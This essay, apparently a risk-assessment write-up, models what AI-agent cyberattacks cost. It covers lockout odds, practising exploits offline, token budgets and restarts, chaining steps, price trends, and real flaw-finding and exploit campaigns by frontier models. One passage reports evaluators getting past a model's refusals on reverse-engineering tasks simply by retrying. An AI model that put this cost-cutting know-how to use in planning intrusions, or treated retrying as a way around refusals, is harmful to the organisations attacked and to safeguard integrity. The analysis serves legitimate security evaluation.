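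An intruder usually doesn't know in advance which failure will be the last. Let q be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise, with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), the attempt fails without a lockout and the attacker is back at the start. If S is the chance of eventual success, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S

and solving for S gives

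S = p/(p + (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of locking the attacker out, the attacker eventually succeeds only 29% of the time, even with an unlimited budget. The simple formula gives an expected cost of 50c, but the campaign lasts only 14.5 attempts on average. The chance of eventual success would be 67% if 1% of failures ended the campaign, and 9% if 20% did. The odds are about even when a failure is as likely to end the campaign as an attempt is to succeed.

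Making attempts cheaper does not raise S, but greater skill does. Doubling p from 2% to 4% raises S from 29% to 45%. Halving q instead has the same effect to within a percentage point, so stealth is about as valuable as a higher success rate. For a state-backed group attacking one sensitive live system, Irregular considers a high chance of success within a few attempts potentially more important than cost. A failed attempt on such a system can also bring legal or political trouble.

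Irregular gives no figure for q, so the 5% is only an illustration. The real value depends on how conspicuous the attempts are and how closely the defenders watch, and it probably rises during a campaign as suspicious events accumulate. If so, the formula, which keeps q constant, overestimates a patient attacker's chance of success.

An attacker who will take any target can largely ignore the lockout. Campaigns are shorter and fewer of them succeed, and the two effects cancel, so average spending on attempts is still c/p per success. What the attacker loses is targets, at a rate of (1 − p)q/p per success, or 2.45 in the example. If each lockout costs L, for a new account or for preparing a new target, the expected cost per success is

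(c + (1 − p)qL)/p

With $1 attempts and an L of $1,000, that is $2,500, against $50 without lockouts. Here too, almost none of the cost is computing.

### Practising offline, attacking once

The chance of a lockout depends on where the attempts take place. Many organisations use software that anyone can buy or download. An attacker can install a copy on a private machine, let an agent attack it and restore the machine after each failure. The target's defenders don't see these attempts, so q is zero, and the attacker can see whether the exploit works. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, $459 buys enough attempts for a 99% chance of a working exploit.

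Using the exploit is a separate step with its own success rate. The real system may run a different version or have extra protection, and the attacker may get only one try before the defenders react. If that try works 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 69% of the time. More practice on the copy can't raise that above 70% unless it also makes the exploit more reliable on the live system.

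A failed attempt can also expose the exploit. If the defenders report the flaw and the software's maintainers fix it, the exploit stops working against everyone who installs the fix. The attacker then has to pay to develop another exploit.

Some steps can't be practised on an exact copy of the target, such as deceiving a particular employee or attacking a service that an organisation wrote itself and runs only on its own machines. The attacker can build an imitation from what is visible from outside, but the imitation is an imperfect verifier. An exploit that works on it may fail against the real target, and the attacker may find that out only by trying it there.

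## How long should an attempt run, and what do several steps cost together?

An attacker with $100 can buy ten attempts with a limit of $10 each or a hundred with a limit of $1 each. A longer attempt costs more but is more likely to succeed, so a higher limit can raise or lower the expected cost c/p.

### What a larger budget buys

AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens come from a joint study with Irregular, published in March 2026, in which agents ran for much longer than evaluators usually allow. Irregular capped its runs at 1,000 turns. Each organisation used its own private cyber tasks and tested models released no later than November 2025. No model can process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI added compaction, which condenses the older parts of the record.

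The newer models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while the older ones gained less. Success rates on AISI's tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from one to two million, but cost 25 times as much. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

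Even so, AISI's runs cost only about $10 on average. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to $20 on most hard ones, with a few approaching $100. The study covers only cyber tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software engineering tasks.

### The cheapest limit

AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success on difficult challenges falls and then rises as the limit increases. If the limit is very low, hardly any runs have time to finish, and the attacker pays for many that achieve nothing. If it is very high, much of the extra money is spent continuing runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or faces a problem it can't solve.

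Logarithmic growth is enough to produce this shape. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The table's figures are based on a logarithmic curve through those two points, a price of $10 per 50 million tokens, and the assumption that every run uses its full token limit.

| Limit (tokens) | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
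|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1% | $0.24 | $23 |
| 2 million | 5% | $0.40 | $8 |
| 2.9 million | 8% | $0.58 | $7 |
| 10 million | 18% | $2 | $11 |
| 50 million | 30% | $10 | $33 |

On such a curve, the success rate at budget b is g × ln(b/b₀), where b₀ is the budget at which successes begin and g is a constant. The cost per success is proportional to b/ln(b/b₀), which is lowest when ln(b/b₀) = 1, or when b is about 2.7 times b₀. This budget is far below the one that gives the highest success rate.

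### Some tasks need long runs

At $8 per success against $33, short runs look like the better buy. Whether they are depends on which tasks make up the averages.

Suppose each short run has a 5% chance of solving any given task, each long run has a 30% chance, and a long run costs as much as 25 short ones. For the cost of one long run, an attacker can make 25 short runs and raise the chance of at least one success from 30% to 72%. Now suppose instead that short runs always solve only the same 5 tasks in 100, while long runs always solve those 5 and 25 more. The average success rates are the same, but 25 short runs per task still solve only 5 tasks. An attacker who needs one of the 25 additional tasks must use a long run, which costs $10.

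The 8% of tasks that AISI's agents solved only above 10 million tokens suggest that some tasks are of this kind. They don't prove it, because AISI ran each task only five times (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). A task with a 10% chance of success per run within 10 million tokens would go unsolved in all five runs 59% of the time.

Stronger evidence comes from the smallest number of tokens with which any agent has solved a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared this minimum with the time a skilled person needs, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. The minimum rose nearly in proportion to that time, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model with fewer than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network intrusion that would take an expert about 20 hours.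 If a task requires a minimum number of tokens, p is zero for any run limited to fewer, and repeating the run doesn't help.

The minimum length of an attempt can fall as models improve. AISI later found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite within 2.5 million tokens.

### When to abandon a run

In 1993, the computer scientists Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman studied programs that always reach the right answer but take a random amount of time. Some of these programs usually finish quickly but occasionally run for an extremely long time, so stopping a slow run and restarting with new random choices can be faster.

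Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that someone who knows how the running times are distributed can do no better than to use the same limit every time. If T is the amount a run would have to spend to succeed, the best limit t is the one that minimises

E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t)

This ratio is c/p again, since the numerator is the average cost of an attempt with that limit and the denominator is the attempt's chance of success. At the best limit, another dollar spent on the current run is no more likely to bring success than a dollar spent on fresh runs.

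An attacker who doesn't know the distribution of running times can use a fixed sequence of limits: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. Most runs are short, and longer ones appear less often. The expected total running time is worse than with the ideal limit by at most a logarithmic factor. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) covers the case where one schedule has to serve many problems with different running times, which is closer to what an attacker with many targets faces.

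Limiting the spending on each run could save a lot in Irregular's network challenge, where successful runs cost $7.15 on average. If every success came within the first $10, a $10 limit would reduce the expected cost from $965 to about $238. If the limit cut off half the successes, the expected cost would still fall to a little over $470. Irregular doesn't publish the spread of costs among its successful runs, so the actual saving is unknown.

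Early progress may be a poor guide to which runs will fail, so stopping only the runs that are going badly may not work better than a fixed limit. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents on software issues. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors had some ability to tell hard issues from easy ones, but did no better than chance at telling a successful run from a failed run on the same issue.

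Srinivasan and colleagues then used the records to simulate restarts under a shared token cap. In 216 of 224 configurations, letting the first run continue solved more issues with fewer tokens than either of their restart rules. With one model and a cap of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of the issues, while restarting the less promising half of the runs solved 41.5%. But their largest cap was 100,000 tokens, so an abandoned run had used at least a fifth of the cap. The result is therefore little evidence about whether to abandon a run after 20 million tokens when the attacker can use many more.

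An attacker can also stop without restarting on the same target. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents estimated at each turn whether they could still finish within their budget, and the harness ended the run if they judged they couldn't. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That loss is minor if half of all runs succeed, but if only 4% do, a drop of 1.6 points eliminates 40% of the successes, which could cancel the saving.

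### One long run or several shorter ones?

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with up to ten shorter runs at the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the largest budgets, ten runs did better on average on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the share solved rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software, it rose only from 67.3% to 70.1%.

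Splitting the budget across several runs began to help at about 219,000 total tokens for the exam questions and at least 23 million for the software repairs. An agent that has to explore a codebase before changing it repeats that work in every new run. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did worse with ten runs than with one on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. McFadyen and colleagues did not include cyber tasks in this comparison, but intrusion, like software repair, requires exploration.

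The best length for an attempt may lie between the extremes. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave agents 100 million tokens on open-ended problems that are scored rather than passed or failed. They measured progress in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one player keeps the best of n independent tries and another keeps the best of m, the overall best is equally likely to be any of the n + m tries, so the odds are n to m. Making ten times as many tries is therefore worth exactly 400 points.

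At first, the agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens, but later they gained less. Liu and colleagues propose ending each session and starting a new one when this gain drops below 400 points. On a shape-packing problem, the agent reached that point at 38 million tokens. Three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which corresponds to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. Their stated rule rounds 100/38 down to two sessions, but they report its prediction as three, so the experiment supports using a few medium-length sessions better than it supports the exact rule.

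Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to one approach and then has increasing difficulty switching. More tokens improve the solution within that approach, whereas a new session may choose a better approach. The same could happen to an agent that pursues the wrong flaw in a program, but an almost-working exploit is worth much less than an almost-optimal packing.

### The cost of five steps in a row

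Most harmful projects involve several hazardous steps. Suppose there are five, and each try at a step costs $2 and succeeds 30% of the time. If the attacker can check and save each success, the costs of the steps simply add up:

5 × $2/0.3 = $33

If any failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, all five steps have to succeed in a row. The chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.243%, so success takes about 412 passes on average. An attacker who notices each failure at once pays for the second step in only 30% of passes, for the third in 9%, and so on. The average pass then costs $2.85, and the whole chain costs about $1,173. If the attacker can detect failures only at the end, every pass costs the full $10, and the chain costs about $4,115.

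For n steps with the same c and p, the three costs are nc/p, c(1 − pⁿ)/((1 − p)pⁿ) and nc/pⁿ. The gap between them depends heavily on how reliable the agent is:

| Success rate per step | Every success saved | Back to start, stop at first failure | Back to start, pay for all five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 | $222,220 | $1,000,000 |
| 30% | $33 | $1,173 | $4,115 |
| 60% | $17 | $59 | $129 |
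| 90% | $11 | $14 | $17 |

If the attacker can save progress, each additional step with a 30% success rate adds $6.67. Otherwise, each additional step more than triples the total cost, and ten steps cost about $484,000 even if the attacker ends each run at the first failed step. An agent can therefore do well on single steps but poorly on the whole sequence. Irregular found a similar pattern in December 2025, when GPT-5.2-Codex performed strongly on well-defined technical tasks but showed limitations in scenarios with several stages.

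The attacker doesn't need to save after every step. A single save after the third step reduces the $1,173 to $132.

An agent that retries a failed step within the same run keeps its earlier progress, which it would lose if the run ended. This is one reason long runs can solve tasks that short ones almost never do. In the five-step example, a run limited to five tries succeeds only if every try works, and a success costs $4,115. A success costs $130 with a limit of ten tries and $36 with a limit of 25.

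Progress can also survive a restart. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that stops coding runs likely to fail. With one model, restarting from nothing raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, while passing the saved work to the next run raised it to 71.8%. But *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models how the record of a failed attempt can contaminate the next one, in which case a clean restart is better. One strategy tested in *AgentRewind* (2026) gives the agent a fresh environment and keeps only a file of notes on its earlier failures.

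### What makes a step separable

A step is separable if the attacker can work on it until it succeeds and then never has to repeat it. This requires a verifier for that step alone, a result that lasts, and a way to return to that result when the next step fails. A working exploit saved in a file meets all three, and so does a copy of a test machine that the attacker can restore. Access to a live network may not, since defenders can remove an intruder at any time.

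Checking is usually worth its price. If each check in the five-step example cost $5, more than the try itself, the chain would cost $117, still a tenth of the cost without saved progress. An unreliable check is a bigger problem than an expensive one, because the attacker builds on wrong results. If the check passes every real success and also 5% of failures, about 10% of the saved results are false. If the later steps go ahead anyway, only 58% of completed chains are correct at every step.

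Saved progress may also last for a while and then disappear. Let r be the chance that a failed try costs the attacker everything gained so far. The chance of completing the next step before that happens is

a = p/(p + (1 − p)r)

which has the same form as the chance of success before a lockout. The expected cost of the chain is then

c/((1 − p)r) × (1/aⁿ − 1)

In the example, the chain costs $53 if a tenth of failures wipe out the progress and $267 if half do. Fairly secure progress is therefore nearly as good as permanent progress.

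### Multiplying average success rates

The calculation without saved progress multiplies the success rates of the steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent. They may not be on a real target, because a badly defended organisation is likely to be easy at every stage. Suppose each step succeeds 50% of the time on half the targets and 10% of the time on the other half, so the average is still 30%. A pass through all five steps then succeeds on a random target 1.56% of the time, more than six times the 0.243% that multiplying the averages gives, and nearly all of the successes are on the easy half.

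Whether an agent succeeds depends strongly on the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also proves that one can't tell from the usual curve of success against task length whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works through a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve in either case. To find what a chain of steps costs, an evaluator therefore has to measure several steps on the same target.

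### When one step almost never works

If four steps each succeed 30% of the time and the fifth only 0.1% of the time, the chain costs about $2,027 with saved progress, and the hard step accounts for $2,000 of it. Making the other four steps certain to succeed would save less than $19. If a person could do the hard step for $500, the total would fall to $527.

Without saved progress, the order of the steps also affects the cost. The chain costs about $352,000 if the hard step comes last and $247,000 if it comes first, because most attempts then fail before the attacker pays for the other four steps. Trying the hard step first makes sense even when progress can be saved, since the attacker learns whether the project is feasible before paying for the rest. If that step's success rate is zero, the agent can't complete the chain at any price.

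## Is an attempt getting cheaper?

An attempt at a task that models could already do a year ago now costs much less. But an attempt with the newest model has tended to cost more than one with its predecessor, because newer models work for longer on harder tasks. How much an attacker saves therefore depends on whether older or cheaper models can already do the step.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of an attempt is

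c = tokens used × average price per token + charges for tools and rented computers

The average price per token is hard to guess from a price list because providers charge several rates. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which itemises the AI work behind it, lists four rates per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol: $2.00 for new input, $2.50 for input the provider stores for reuse, $0.20 for input already stored (cached) and $10.00 for output.

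Cached input matters most for agents. At every turn, the harness sends the model the record of the run, nearly all of which it has sent before. In the Kimi K3 coding runs that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined, cached input made up about 90% of the tokens at the lowest effort setting, new input 6.6% and output 3.6%. At the model's list prices, output still made up 54% of the bill.

With the same mix and GPT-6 Sol's prices, a run of 10 million tokens costs about $7. Without caching it would cost about $23, and multiplying all the tokens by the output price would give an estimate of $100.

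Token prices leave out some expenses. *PCF All The Way Down* excludes charges for tool calls, such as web searches. An attacker may also need to rent the machine the agent works on, or several machines to imitate a target's network. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented hardware pays for computing time instead of tokens, so their cost per token depends on how busy they keep the hardware.

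The harness also affects the cost of a task. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents on data analysis and found that having several agents work together multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models. The choice of model made a far larger difference. At October 2026 list prices, a task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, a factor of about 154.

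### Several ways to a cheaper success

The expected cost per success, c/p, falls if an attempt uses fewer tokens, if tokens or machines get cheaper, or if the success rate rises. For example, if renting a machine adds $1 to the $7 run above and 4% of attempts succeed, the expected cost per success is $200.

| Change | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 | 4% | $200 |
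| Half the tokens, or half the price per token | $4.50 | 4% | $113 |
| Twice the success rate | $8 | 8% | $100 |
| Three times the tokens, five times the success rate | $22 | 20% | $110 |
| Free tokens | $1 | 4% | $25 |

In the fourth case, each attempt costs nearly three times as much as before, but a success costs just over half as much. A success still costs money when tokens are free, because the attacker has to rent the machine for 25 attempts.

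Sometimes the success rate rises without a new model or a price change. On one of the software issues in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the agent succeeded 47% of the time at low effort when given the original issue text, and 99.6% of the time when given structured descriptions of the same issue.

A more expensive model can cost less per success if it succeeds more often, but a large price gap is hard to make up. At the prices in *Same Context, Different Agents*, GPT-6 Astra would cost $8.46 per success even if it never failed. GLM would cost less per success as long as it succeeded on more than 0.65% of attempts.

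A more reliable model can become the cheaper option when results are expensive to check. Suppose GLM succeeds 1% of the time and Astra 50%. If checking is free, a success costs $5.50 with GLM and about $17 with Astra. If an expert has to examine every result for $50, a success costs about $5,000 with GLM and $117 with Astra. Lockouts also favour the more reliable model, since the loss from each failure is then much larger than the price of the tokens.

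Erol and colleagues found that the cheapest model changed with the difficulty of the task. For two-digit additions, a correct answer cost about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with a high price per token, as with the small Llama-3.1-8B. On the AIME mathematics problems, the average cost, including an expert's work when the model failed, was $15.33 with Llama, $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.85 with o1. The cost was lowest with o1 because it replaced most of the expert's work.

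### How fast are prices falling?

Estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from less than 50% to more than 99%. Much of the gap comes from differences in which prices are measured and what is held constant.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, chose scores on six benchmarks and used data from April 2023 to March 2025 to follow the lowest price per token of any model that reached them. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900.

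The highest figures are based on few models and short periods. The steepest trend in Epoch's data is for matching GPT-4o on the science questions. It is based on four models released within seven months of each other, over which the price per million tokens fell from $7.50 to $0.12. Extending that trend to a full year gives a factor of roughly 900. Epoch cautioned that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

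The price per token also doesn't reflect changes in the number of tokens a task takes. If a new model charges half as much per token but uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a whole benchmark by the price per token at the time. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025, and their main estimates include only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

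The price of a benchmark run at a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on the science questions and about 12 on mathematics, which the paper summarises as 5 to 10. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the estimate was 4.7, but it came from only 13 data points and had a 90% confidence interval of 0.7 to 32, where a factor below 1 means the price rose. This estimate is the most relevant to an attacker, because software repair is more like exploit writing than exam questions are, but it is also the least certain.

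Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from Epoch's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the early period in which prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Erol and colleagues also tracked falling costs, and found that the cost of a correct answer to complex mathematics problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025.

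While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the best current model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with an example in which the price of inference falls to a tenth but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best available result becomes ten times as expensive.

Agents also use more tokens because harder tasks often require more steps. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks, and that models haven't become more expensive relative to people. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as human labour on tasks of the length they complete half the time. Even if that figure covers only one attempt, a success would cost about 6% as much as human labour, since it would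 take two attempts on average.

New capabilities may also get cheaper faster than old ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of scoring in the highest range on the science questions fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. If hazardous steps follow the same pattern, a step that has just become possible will be expensive at first, but its price will drop quickly.

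### Have prices stopped falling?

The decline is much slower in more recent data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used 4,605 benchmark scores to place 782 models on a common scale of capability, and compared their capability with their list prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of 1.7.

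The list prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. New models were released at prices close to those of the models they surpassed, so buyers gained by switching to them. An attacker who stayed with one familiar model and harness would have saved very little.

Zhu's estimate averages all models on sale, but an attacker needs only the cheapest one that is good enough. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by 37% a year. Among models above the cutoff for the top quarter, it fell by 57% a year, a factor of 2.3. Even this rate is far below Epoch's range, probably in part because Zhu's data begin about when Epoch's end.

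The whole decline in Zhu's main index took place in 2025. From January to July 2026 the index rose slightly, though the interval is consistent with a moderate fall or rise. Seven months is too short a period to show that the decline has ended, especially as half of the earlier fall came in two months when new models appeared. List prices exclude discounts, including those for cached input, which greatly affect the cost of running agents.

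The price per completed task is even less certain. Zhu published a result in August 2026 and withdrew it in the November revision. The calculation multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, but the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. One version of the index is consistent with anything from a 46% fall to a fourfold rise per year.

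Epoch researchers Emberson and Roodman reached a firmer conclusion in 2026 by finding the lowest cost of reaching a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. According to Zhu's summary, that cost has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Epoch AI gave the same figure in a September 2026 article. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, too few to confirm or refute the figure.

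| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from the cheapest model with a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run with a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given performance | Since 2023 | About 13 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | A token at a given capability, averaged over the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
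| Zhu, not adjusted | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

Emberson and Roodman's measure and that of Gundlach and colleagues are the closest to the cost of an attempt for an attacker who has a fixed task and can choose any model, because both include the number of tokens. If the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, a step that cost $1,000 would cost between about $77 and $200 a year later. Applying those rates to the coming year would be risky, because Zhu's index moved little in the first half of 2026.

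### What the cheaper open-weight models can do

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on cyber tasks. The open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

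AISI estimated costs from the developers' advertised prices. The first comparison below covers runs of 100 million tokens in a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks. The other two cover shorter tasks that both models in each pair solved every time.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
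| Task that both always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Task that both always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. But ordinary variation between providers is too small to explain the cost difference between DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5.

On the shorter tasks, an attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than one with a model released five months earlier. Both models succeeded every time, so a success was also about 45 times cheaper. The comparison doesn't cover harder tasks that DeepSeek solved only occasionally, where failed attempts would add to the cost of each success.

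DeepSeek V4-Pro also occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times, which adds almost nothing to the cost at 28 cents per task.

On longer tasks, the cheapest model fell further behind. AISI's main range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was already below the frontier at the time. The closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

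An attacker can buy 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, so DeepSeek is the cheaper way to reach a given step if it succeeds more than 1.4% as often as Opus. If Opus reaches the step in half its runs, DeepSeek breaks even at a success rate of 0.7%. A model with that rate would fail all ten runs of a test like AISI's 93% of the time. Ten runs are therefore too few to show that DeepSeek is the more expensive choice, even though they are enough to show that it is less capable on average.

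DeepSeek's low price doesn't help an attacker if the model can't reach the step at all. AISI notes that it can't tell from its results whether a model stops because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. If the model can't keep a long plan going, an attacker who can save progress might get around this by starting a new run from the last completed step. If it lacks the skill, the attacker could use the cheap model up to that step and pay for a more capable one only for that step.

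If the lag stays at four to seven months, an attempt that requires an expensive closed model today will be possible at cheaper open-weight prices in roughly that time. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large gains that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

### Does each new model lower the cost of a success?

In Irregular's tests, the cost per success fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 but not from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* extends the comparison by one generation.

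The success rates help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol brought no saving. On short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Irregular measured an average success rate of 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92% for GPT-5.5. In simulated network attacks, the rates were 98% and 100%. Because p was almost unchanged on these tasks, the cost of a success could only have fallen if the cost of an attempt had fallen.

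GPT-6 Astra was a much larger advance. Its average success rate on the multi-stage scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber, where agents attack current software and hardware without being told of any flaw, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular also reports that Astra's successful runs were "substantially less expensive", assuming the same price per token for both models.

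Under that assumption, the cost comparison only compares the number of tokens used. If Astra's tokens cost more than Sol's, the saving is smaller and could disappear. The comparison also leaves out failed runs, which often make up most of the cost of a success.

An example with invented run costs shows how much the failures matter. Suppose a successful run with Sol costs $10 and a failed one $40. At a 27% success rate, there are 2.7 failures for every success, so each success costs $118 including the failed runs. Halving the cost of the successful run saves only $5. Also raising the success rate to 59% lowers the total to $33, because there are then only 0.7 failures per success. If Astra's failed runs cost $80, twice as much as Sol's, a success would cost $61.

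Astra's higher success rate is therefore better evidence than the cost of its successful runs that a success is cheaper with Astra than with Sol. On the multi-stage scenarios, that would hold as long as an attempt with Astra cost less than 2.2 times as much as one with Sol. In short tasks that test how well a model avoids detection, the success rate rose only from 51% to 52%, so Astra would lose its advantage there if an attempt cost 2% more.

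Changes between assessments can't be added up into a long-term trend, because the tests change too. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in vulnerability research and exploitation was 91% in its own assessment but 85% in the one that compared it with Astra. Neither model solved any FrontierCyber challenge in the hardest category, so those challenges have no measured cost per success.

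## What does it cost to find and exploit a software flaw?

An attacker can cheaply make many attempts to find a software flaw and write an exploit for it, because they can practise on a private copy of the program and check the results automatically.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they search for software flaws at Anthropic. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet access, and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its guesses, and either reports a flaw with an input that demonstrates it or reports nothing.

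For memory errors, the check is nearly perfect, because a standard testing tool stops the program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports of bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and every bug was real. But a real bug isn't necessarily useful to an attacker. According to Anthropic, the work produced 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. Logic errors, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in, are harder to confirm automatically because they don't cause the tool to stop the program.

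An exploit can be just as easy to check. The tester hides a random secret where only a successful intruder could read it, then checks whether the agent returns it.

### A thousand runs over OpenBSD

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls. About 1,000 runs with Claude Mythos Preview cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious, found in a run that cost under $50, was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash OpenBSD machines over the network.

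A run therefore cost less than $20 on average. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, the average cost per finding was at most about $330 to $560. Counting every run, finding the most serious flaw cost up to $20,000, about 400 times as much as the single run that found it.

Carlini and colleagues point out that the $50 figure only makes sense with full hindsight. They had told each agent to concentrate on a different file, so the thousand runs were closer to a search across many files than to repeated attempts on one. Somebody who already knew the right file could have found the flaw for about $50, or for a few times that if the model sometimes overlooks it. Anyone who didn't know the file would also have to pay for runs on the others.

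Guessing well where the bugs are lowers the cost of finding them. Before the search, the model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files.

The $20,000 figure also depends on hindsight, though less obviously. It is the cost of the whole search divided by one finding, which was picked out afterwards as the most serious, and that method always gives the cost of the whole search. An attacker who had decided in advance to accept any useful flaw might have counted several successes, while one who needed to take control of a machine, rather than crash it, might have counted none. Even if one success in 1,000 runs is the right count, a 95% confidence interval for the expected cost per success runs from about $3,600 to $790,000.

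A search of FFmpeg, a program that many video services use, cost about the same per run. Several hundred runs, costing roughly $10,000 in total, found several important vulnerabilities, including one that automated tests and human reviewers had missed for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could turn this last vulnerability into a working exploit.

These totals cover the runs but not the security contractors Anthropic paid to check reports before it sent them to the software's maintainers. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reviews. Reviewing several dozen OpenBSD findings would add roughly $2,000 to $3,000 at $50 a check, the price assumed earlier for half an hour of an expert's time.

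### From a flaw to an exploit

Exploiting a flaw has cost more than finding one. In March 2026, Anthropic reported asking Opus 4.6 to exploit Firefox vulnerabilities that the model had found, and estimated that exploiting a vulnerability cost ten times as much as finding it. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits, or about $2,000 each. Because there were only two successes, the 95% interval for the cost per exploit is wide, from about $550 to $16,500.

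The two exploits worked only because Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections, most importantly the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. An attacker targeting ordinary Firefox would need another exploit to escape the sandbox, and the $2,000 doesn't include the cost of that exploit.

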